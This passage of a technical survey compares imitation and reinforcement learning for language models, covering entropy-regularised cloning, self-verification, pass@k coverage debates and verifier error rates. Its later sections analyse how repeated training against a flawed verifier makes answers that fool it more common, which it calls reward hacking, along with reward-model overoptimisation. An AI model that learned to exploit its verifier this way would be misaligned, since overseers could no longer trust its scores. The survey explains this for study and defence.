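Joshi and colleagues' algorithm must keep a weight for every candidate rule, which is infeasible if the candidates are all the possible settings of a large network. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) call the method generally intractable and propose a small change to ordinary cloning.

They begin with another case in which cloning fails. Suppose each question has three possible answers, of which the first two are correct and the third is wrong. The solver gives each correct answer half the time and never gives the wrong one. The learner can represent this policy exactly. It can also represent policies that give one correct answer a probability of 5/8, the other 1/8 and the wrong one 1/4, with the favoured answer varying from question to question. If every training question is different, one of these policies will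 favour exactly the answers that the solver happened to give. That policy's log loss on the training data is 0.47 per question, compared with 0.69 for the solver's own policy, so cloning selects it, and the learner then answers wrongly a quarter of the time.

The log loss depends only on the probability the learner gives to the answer in the training set. It ignores where the rest of the probability goes, though a verifier would penalize any that falls on wrong answers. Dhanakshirur and colleagues therefore add a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread, to discourage the learner from scattering probability over answers that nobody demonstrated. They prove that a penalty of this general kind makes learning succeed when the policies have only finitely many distinct patterns of allowed answers and no allowed answer is too rare.

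They tested it on GSM8K (school maths problems), MBPP (short Python programs) and MATH (competition maths), with models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the best penalty strength for each test.

| Model and test | Ordinary cloning | With entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| 1.5B, MBPP | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| 7B, MATH | 42.0 | 47.2 |

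Choosing the best penalty strength after seeing the results slightly overstates the gain, but every strength tested beat ordinary cloning on average. On the programming test, most of the gain disappeared at the strongest penalty. The improvement also largely disappeared when the training data contained only final answers, without the reasoning, as expected if it comes from problems with many correct solutions. Penalising entropy somewhat resembles lowering the temperature, but the two aren't the same, because the penalty still improved the learner when the versions with and without it always wrote their most probable token.

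So an imitator can gain four to nine points without a verifier scoring its attempts. Dhanakshirur and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement, but if another study finds that reinforcement beats ordinary fine-tuning by five points on one of these tasks, a better cloning loss might have closed much of the gap. The improved learners were still correct far less often than their training solutions, which were all supposed to be correct.

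### How well models judge their own answers

A developer with neither an answer key nor human judgements could let the model judge its own answers. Song and colleagues measured how much this helps, using models released up to 2024. For each problem, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each once. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so that such training would not confound the results.

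The smallest models gained nothing on school and competition maths with nearly every method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. With a stable method, such as having the model reason and then score the answer out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gap and a stronger writer reduced it, probably because its mistakes were harder to spot.

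The Sudoku results show that the computational and measured gaps can differ widely, because a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues used 4 × 4 puzzles, whose solutions a few lines of code could check. In the Qwen-2 family, filtering changed the accuracy of the three smaller models by less than 0.1 points, but it raised the accuracy of the largest, with 72 billion parameters, from 8.8% to 25.8%.

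Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers. On school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both large and small models. Over the same rounds, the smallest model solved a shrinking share of problems at least once in many attempts. One explanation is that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and gradually stopped producing them.

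On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion with newer models. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models consistently learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure faster than the ability to recognise it.

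A similar difference appears in commercial models. Asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. Given a proposed score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model will therefore accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the incorrect score 2.4% of the time. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing scores and judging them.

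Models can also fail at recognizing correct answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained a model on a new answer to an old question, it began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A verifier with this flaw would reward both answers.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain most of their disagreement. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a correct answer to recognise. In Song and colleagues' test, the model could recognise a correct answer only if it had written one, and the wrong answers were ones plausible enough for it to have written. Reinforcement is more like this second test, because a verifier can only reward answers the learner already produces at least occasionally, so a model gets no benefit from being able to recognise a correct answer it never writes.

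In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at judging solutions. They used GRPO to train two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. One version earned rewards for solving maths problems, and the other for correctly saying whether its own solutions were right. An answer key determined the reward in both cases. Each model then judged solutions written by a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

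| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to solve problems did not change the smallest model's judgement and made the 3B model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at generating answers does not make a model better at verifying them. Their figures support this for the two smaller models, but the 7B model's judgement improved by 4.4 points from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to judge, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

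Training in judgement carried over to solving. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the models trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. The largest judge also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem. This is some evidence that judging teaches a model skills it can use when writing answers, but the judges had learned from an answer key, so it doesn't show that a model can improve by relying on its own judgements.

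If a model's judgement stays the same while its answers improve, its remaining mistakes become harder for it to catch. That would help explain why the gains in Song and colleagues' experiments ran out so quickly. An answer key doesn't have this problem, because its reliability doesn't depend on how many mistakes the model has already corrected.

### Whether judging is easier in general

Many plans for training and supervising AI systems rely on judging an answer being easier than producing one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike discusses a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the bugs in the code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

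John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that judging is not easier in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. The usual intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition, so he thinks it shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

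A common reply is that this compares two different jobs. The writer has to produce one program of their own choosing, while the judge has to assess any program that anyone could write. A customer who wants a program that stops can send back anything unclear and ask for a simpler one, which works well when simple solutions exist. A verifier used in training can also reject whatever it can't follow, but the learner will then avoid good solutions that are hard to follow.

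Wentworth also raises a more practical objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks the alignment researcher Paul Christiano regards checking as easy in a fairly deep sense. If that were true, people could safely delegate work they don't know how to do. But Wentworth argues that the ordinary goods in his house may well have flaws their buyers never noticed. One could reply that the buyer of a refrigerator would still find it easier to spot its flaws than to build a better one.

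These two positions are compatible, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one and still be hard. Swamy and colleagues' explanation requires only that the judge be easier to learn than the policy, since such a judge will make better use of the same data. But the judge's accuracy in absolute terms limits how good the final behaviour can be, because training will not remove a flaw that the judge can't detect, and may make it more common if the flaw raises the score.

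The difficulty of judging also depends on what the judge is asked. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which someone can quickly check to see whether it works. That quick check covers only the features a visitor can see. To confirm that the site has no security holes, a judge would have to rule out every possible attack, which may be harder than writing a secure site. Leike's arrangement helps because the person only has to confirm one reported hole at a time, but it can't establish that the second model has reported them all.

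Finally, writing the verifier is itself a form of generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares models that judge a proposed answer with models that must list every acceptable answer in advance, and finds the listing harder. A developer who used such a list as an answer key would mark some correct answers wrong. The paper also discusses an earlier, contrary finding for software tests, where language models were better at writing a test's expected result than at saying which expected results were correct. So asking a model to check the unit tests it wrote for its own training may not be much of a safeguard.

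## What the learner must already be able to produce

A verifier can only reward answers that the learner writes, so reinforcement makes no progress on a problem if every attempt fails. Researchers call the probability that the starting model gives to good attempts its coverage.

### The chance of a first success

Let p be the learner's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A group of k independent attempts then contains at least one success with probability

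$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts in a group, this probability falls quickly as p shrinks:

| Success rate p | Groups containing a success | Average number of groups to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 |

A single success can have a large effect: if one attempt in 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure −0.26. But if each attempt at a problem has a 0.0001 probability of being correct, a run that makes 16 attempts on each of ten passes has only a 1.6% chance of ever solving it.

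The reinforcement objective allows large gains even when the learner rarely succeeds. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the closed-form solution given earlier would raise a success rate from 0.01% to 69%. But training can't move towards that policy until the learner happens to produce a solution or learns what it needs from easier problems.

A learner's average score doesn't show how much learning signal it will get. A learner that averages 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each problem, in which case 81% of its groups of attempts provide a signal. But if it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, no group provides a signal, because the attempts in each group are either all right or all wrong.

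Knowing every step of a solution doesn't guarantee coverage either. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so that 9 becomes 2. The models learned each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu then gave them 150 new problems that combined two to four operations, and no model solved any of them in 64 attempts.

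After 150 updates of GRPO, two of the models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% of the problems in one attempt. In a later analysis, Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement began, with 64 attempts at each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for reinforcement to build on.

### Scores for attempts, or solutions to copy

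Coverage also affects how far reinforcement can outdo copying. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two learners that start from the same model. One copies n correct solutions from a demonstrator, while the other writes n solutions of its own and gets a score for each. A solution scores one point for every token left in its budget of H when it reaches the right answer, and nothing if it never does. A correct answer at token 300 of 1,000 scores about 700 points, so a good policy has to be quick as well as correct.

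The result depends on two properties. Heterogeneity measures how much the remaining score on problem x depends on which token the model happens to choose:

$$\sigma_x^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)}\big[Q^D(s_h,a)\big]\Big]$$

Q^D is the expected remaining reward if the demonstrator takes over after action a. Heterogeneity is high when some solutions the model might write are direct and others are roundabout.

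Anti-concentration requires that, on every problem, at least a share c of the starting model's attempts beat its own average by a clear margin:

$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\Big[r(\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)]+\sigma_x\sqrt{\kappa_x}\Big]\;\ge\;c$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, r(τ) is the total score of attempt τ, and κ_x measures how far the demonstrator departs from the starting model on problem x. A failed attempt scores zero, so it can't exceed a positive average. Therefore c can't exceed the success rate on the hardest problem the model ever solves, which makes the condition a form of coverage.

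When heterogeneity is as high as possible, any learner that only copies the demonstrator can fall short of it by order H/√n. Setlur and colleagues' other learner finds the reward models that fit its n scores, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It falls short by at most order H/(cn). Ignoring c and the other constants, the shortfalls are 32 points and 1 point if H and n are both 1,024, and 64 points and 1 point if both are 4,096.

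The copier does worse because every demonstration is correct and nothing marks the quick ones as better, so it learns at the slow 1/√n rate that applies to demonstrators whose behavior varies. The scores identify the quick routes. Both learners still do worse than the demonstrator, so the theorem shows only that the learner with scores beats the copier.

The theorem also restricts who the demonstrator can be. It uses the best policy within a fixed distance κ of the starting model:

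$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi_D(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}-1\Big)^2\Big]\le\kappa$$

If the starting model solves a problem with probability p and a demonstrator solves it with probability q, the distance between them is at least (q−p)²/(p(1−p)). Setlur and colleagues use a limit of κ = 0.5 on this distance in their measurements. If that limit applies to a problem the starting model solves 1% of the time, the best permitted demonstrator solves it only 8% of the time. A teacher that solves it 80% of the time would be at a distance of at least 63. The theorem doesn't cover a teacher that much stronger, so it gives no reason to turn down the teacher's solutions.

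Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on a puzzle. A hidden code turns five input numbers into five tokens, and a response is correct if it contains those tokens in a row. With 1,024 training problems, the clone fell further behind its demonstrator as the token budget grew. The reinforced model stayed close to the demonstrator until the budget became large and the learned verifier became less accurate. The clone did better than the reinforced model when the starting model's attempts varied little.

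The experiments on competition maths used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The clones learned from transcripts containing several wrong solutions followed by a right one. Reinforcement took too much compute at these lengths, so best-of-N stood in for it. In best-of-N, the model writes many solutions and a learned verifier picks one. It was about eight times as efficient as cloning with tokens and six times as efficient with training data. Cloning again did better on problems with low heterogeneity, but most problems were more heterogeneous.

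In both tests, the demonstrator's correct solutions were filtered from the starting model's own attempts, so the imitating model had already benefited from a verifier. The experiments show that scores for all attempts can be more useful than successes alone, which is a narrower finding than that verification beats imitation.

### One attempt or 256

If reinforcement works by making existing successes more common, the starting model should solve the same problems as the trained model when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On maths, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested models for programming and for maths problems with pictures.

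The reinforced models won at pass@1, and their starting models usually caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at k = 128. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
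|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its chance of solving some problems within 256 attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training favours the methods that work on A, so the success rate rises to 95% on A and falls to 0.1% on B. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 48%. But in 256 attempts, the starting model almost always solves both problems at least once, while the reinforced model has only a 23% chance of solving B.

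On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, the starting 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The reinforced model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

The starting model does not always lead at large k. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six reinforcement algorithms, and on the held-out problems pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, about level with the starting model's 69.1%. On the easier MATH500 set, all six scored slightly higher than the starting model. The steady decline with further training is better evidence that reinforcement narrows what a model can solve.

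By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a student distilled from reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its own starting model at every k. This is expected, because cloning can raise the probability of text that the student would never have written on its own. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through large-scale reinforcement, so the student's new coverage came partly from its teacher's reinforcement.

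### What counts as a new capability

A language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so strictly speaking no answer is new to it. Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as what it can produce within a realistic budget of sampling and search. Training that makes behaviours within this support more reliable is elicitation, and training that adds new behaviours to it is creation. On this view, the dispute is about which of the two explains a given improvement, and a higher score alone isn't enough to tell.

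Li and Liu distinguish rare answers from answers behind a barrier. A model will produce a rare answer in full if it is sampled enough times. To reach an answer behind a barrier, the model would have to pass through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling seldom gets there. Li and Liu think reinforcement can help create the capability to reach such answers, but only when something else, such as search, tools or feedback from an environment, changes which attempts the model makes.

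A learner can outperform a demonstrator by becoming reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts. If reinforcement made the model solve all of these reliably, it would outperform a demonstrator who solves half the problems. In practice GRPO reached 28%, so the immediate shortfall was in making the model reliable on problems it could already solve.

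### Is pass@k the right measure?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That many random guesses would include the correct answer nearly two-thirds of the time, so lucky guesses are a serious concern.

To check whether the models were just guessing, they read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. They found sound reasoning for five of the starting model's six clear cases and for four of the reinforced model's six. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, though they could check only a few problems by reading the solutions.

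A second objection is that users want reliable answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem only if at least a share τ of attempts are correct. In the example with problems A and B, training raises Cover@0.5 from zero to half the problems, even though pass@256 falls. The paper also shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with most of the weight on low values of τ. This is a good reason not to rank products by pass@k, but we need a measure that counts rare successes to find out which correct answers were available to reinforce.

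Wen and colleagues' measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if a judge model also accepts its reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) finds that this extra check matters less as models improve. The average gap between CoT-Pass@k and ordinary pass@k was 19.7 points for one generation of models and 4.1 for the next. Raising the limit on answer length changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, so a badly chosen limit could easily distort a comparison between a model that writes short answers and one that writes long ones.

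### Evidence for and against expansion

ProRL (2025), a well-known reply to Yue and colleagues, studied prolonged reinforcement. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL found longer training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, while performance on other tasks reached a plateau. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the range of problems the model could solve shrank, so duration can't be the whole explanation. The survey suggests that the outcome also depends on the starting model and the task.

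Some newer results support the view that reinforcement mainly elicits abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model, always choosing its most probable token, solved only after reinforcement. The starting model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 random samples. But a single sample was already correct 23.5% of the time, so the problems were never far beyond its ability.

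Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 harder problems from four years of AIME. They also tried a hybrid of the starting and reinforced models. It samples from the starting model unless the two models' most probable next tokens differ, in which case it uses the reinforced model's token. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
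|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Reinforced model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The reinforced model's lead disappeared at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid borrowed only about 4% of its tokens, yet in the main run it recovered 90.5% of the gain at pass@1. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright", the reinforced model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. Reinforcement seems to have changed a few decisions, each of which redirected everything the model wrote afterwards.

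The hybrid's lead at 256 attempts suggests that those decisions can be useful without the loss of variety that came with them. It doesn't prove new capability, because the hybrid's lead over the starting model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues note that a combination of two models doesn't show what either can do alone.

Earlier stages of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement at several points during training. After only 4 billion tokens of general training, reinforcement raised its pass@1 on school maths from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. When the model was first fine-tuned to imitate one worked solution per problem, reinforcement still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning,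 not reinforcement, narrows the model's range.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Their test stops at 32 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues' reinforced model was still well ahead at 64 before losing its lead at 256. Yue and colleagues' maths models also began reinforcement without fine-tuning, and their range still narrowed. Bansal and colleagues show, however, that fine-tuning can make the narrowing start sooner. Some of their early runs didn't improve at all, and the results above exclude them.

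The clearest evidence that reinforcement expands what a model can do comes from tasks with many turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing code, querying databases, calling software tools and crossing a simulated frozen lake. The reinforced models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank when each attempt allowed only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

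The reinforced models chose better actions after a mistake, but not in general. In the same situations, they made the better choice only 47% of the time in programming and 43% on the lake. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake first, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. After such a mistake, the reinforced programming model succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

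This is direct evidence that reinforcement can teach recovery, and it suggests why extra attempts may not let the starting model catch up. If an attempt has to recover from ten mistakes, raising the chance of each recovery from 50% to 80% raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 11%. Even with 100 attempts, the starting model would still fail nine times in ten. In Li and Liu's terms, the solution lies behind a barrier, although the starting model might take each individual step.

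Qu's Gemma result is similar. Before reinforcement, the model could do each operation but solved none of the combined test problems in 64 attempts. After reinforcement, it solved half of them within 64 attempts. The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement mostly makes models more reliable on single-answer maths problems they can already solve, while on tasks that join many steps it can help them solve problems that were practically out of reach.

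### Supplying the first successes by imitation

A learner that almost never produces a correct solution can start by imitating a demonstrator. Imitation works even on solutions to which the learner gives almost no probability, so a short phase of it can raise the learner's chance of success from one in ten thousand to a few in a hundred. Reinforcement can continue from there, even if the learner doesn't yet match the demonstrator.

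Qu tested this by giving the models some worked examples of combined problems before GRPO. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement for models that had already learned both operations.

| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

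A hundred examples were enough for both Qwen models to start solving problems. Models that had learned only one of the operations needed more examples. After 100, they solved no problems, either before or after GRPO. After 300, they solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of problems, and GRPO raised this to between 17% and 40%.

More imitation sometimes improved accuracy more than reinforcement did. For Qwen3-1.7B, another 200 examples raised accuracy from 6% to 75%, while reinforcement from the same point reached only 45%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement did better, reaching 31% compared with 19% for more imitation. Worked examples of this puzzle take almost no effort to produce, so the trade-off would be different where each solution takes an expert an hour.

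Imitation can also be limited to the problems that need it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses many samples to find problems at the edge of what the model can solve, then adds a teacher's guidance on a small number of them. Groups of samples that used to fail completely then include some successes, and training continues with reinforcement. Pass@256 improved more consistently than under ordinary reinforcement.

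The teacher can also stay involved throughout training. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on three sets of maths problems. Average accuracy was 25.7% with REINFORCE++, an algorithm similar to GRPO. It was 27.5% with on-policy distillation and 28.4% with distillation followed by reinforcement on the same budget. Accuracy was highest, at 29.3%, when the student learned from both signals at once, with the verifier grading the whole answer and the teacher shifting credit between its tokens.

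The demonstrations in a starting phase should be varied. In Bansal and colleagues' school maths experiment, a model that imitated about 23 solutions to each problem solved more problems within 32 attempts (pass@32) than models trained by reinforcement alone or by imitation followed by reinforcement. With one solution per problem, the best pass@32 came from averaging the imitation and reinforcement updates at every step instead of running one stage after the other.

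Pass@1 is a poor guide to when imitation should stop, because it can be high while most groups of attempts are entirely correct or entirely wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that a starting model's pass@k predicted its score after reinforcement well. A developer should measure pass@k on the training problems as well as a held-out set. Gemma's held-out pass@64 was zero, although the model could already solve six training problems.

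## How wrong the verifier can be before the advantage is lost

A learner that sometimes answers correctly can improve only if the verifier favours its right answers over its wrong ones. How strongly the verifier must favour them depends on whether the aim is to beat the demonstrator itself or a clone of it.

### One round of filtering

Suppose a clone is right 30% of the time on a set of equally hard problems, and its demonstrator is right 60% of the time. A verifier accepts 90% of right answers (its true-positive rate, TPR) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). Out of 100 attempts by the clone, the verifier accepts 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are right, so a learner that reproduced them would beat the demonstrator.

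The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. If p is the learner's accuracy before filtering,

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The clone's odds of being right are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the demonstrator's are 60 to 40, or 1.5. For the clone to overtake the demonstrator in one round, the verifier must accept right answers at more than 1.5/0.43 = 3.5 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the example, this ratio is 4.5. If the verifier accepted 30% of wrong answers, the ratio would be 3, and 56% of accepted answers would be right, which is nearly twice the clone's accuracy but still below the demonstrator's. Any ratio above 1 improves on the clone, but a clone that was right only 1% of the time would need a ratio of nearly 150 to overtake the same demonstrator in one round.

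The table below gives some measured rates. The first three rows come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The last row comes from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten AI agents' checks of their own command-line work with the official tests.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
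|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 89.6% | None | Unlimited |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30 |
| Agents checking their own work | 90.3% | 38.6% | 2.3 |

The judge and the agents' own checks would both fall short of 3.5. The reward model clears it easily, although it rejects nearly four right answers in ten, because a rejected right answer costs only another attempt. (The wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted ones, so it may do worse on a learner's real mistakes.)

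This calculation predicts the learner's new accuracy only if the problems are equally hard. Suppose the clone solves half the problems 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, which still averages 30%. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the accepted answers are still 66% right, but most of them are to easy problems. A learner that copied the accepted answers to each problem would be right 85% of the time on the easy half and 19% on the hard half. Its average would be 52%, below the demonstrator's.

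### When filtering is repeated

A developer can train the learner on the accepted answers, collect new attempts and filter again. If the verifier's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same ratio. With a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the second round raises accuracy from 66% to 90%. The verifier with a ratio of 3, which failed to beat the demonstrator in one round, brings the learner to 79% after two.

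Now suppose the verifier always accepts the same 14 wrong answers and always rejects the other 56, rather than making random errors on wrong answers. It still rejects a tenth of right answers at random. The first round gives the same result as before. In the second, the verifier accepts all the remaining wrong answers and rejects a tenth of the right ones, so accuracy falls.

| Rounds | Errors drawn afresh | Same wrong answers always pass |
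|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 98% | 61% |
| 4 | 99% | 58% |

By the fourth round the learner is worse than the demonstrator again, and more rounds would eventually take it below 30%. A developer who measured both verifiers on the clone's original answers would have found identical error rates.

Reinforcement pushes the learner towards this second kind of error. A wrong answer that always passes earns an average score of 1, while a right answer earns 0.9, so training favours the wrong one. This can happen even when the error starts out rare. If one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that always gets a wrong answer past the verifier, the trick barely changes the measured false-positive rate, but after about 54 rounds of filtering at these rates it would be as common as right answers. Reinforcement can get there faster, because it gives extra weight to answers that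 score above average. Learning to exploit a verifier in this way is called reward hacking.

### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers had often seen true quality fall when they trained too hard against a reward model, but measuring the effect with human judges was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they trained the learner against a proxy and used the gold model to measure its true quality.

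They measured how far the learner had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) Under the first formula, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β−1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score mostly kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

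A gold score of zero corresponds to the quality of the starting model, which had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The curves therefore show how much reinforcement improves on imitation and how that gain can be lost, but not whether the reinforced model ever outperformed the people who wrote the demonstrations.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A larger learner started better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

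Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from training, which pushes the learner towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality would still rise with the proxy's score.

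Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified problem in which the qualities of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and q the share of all answers that are relevant to a typical prompt, the gain over the starting model is at most

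$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2qM)\}}$$

With q = 0.01, ten thousand comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million can support at most 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. The formula also suggests how far to let the learner move, since a K much larger than the logarithm adds risk without raising the limit. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best true score did grow roughly as the square root of log M. Those tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show how well the rule fits a policy trained by reinforcement.

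### Random errors

For random errors, theory gives a much more forgiving threshold than 3.5. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a flow of probability between right and wrong answers. If w is the learner's share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

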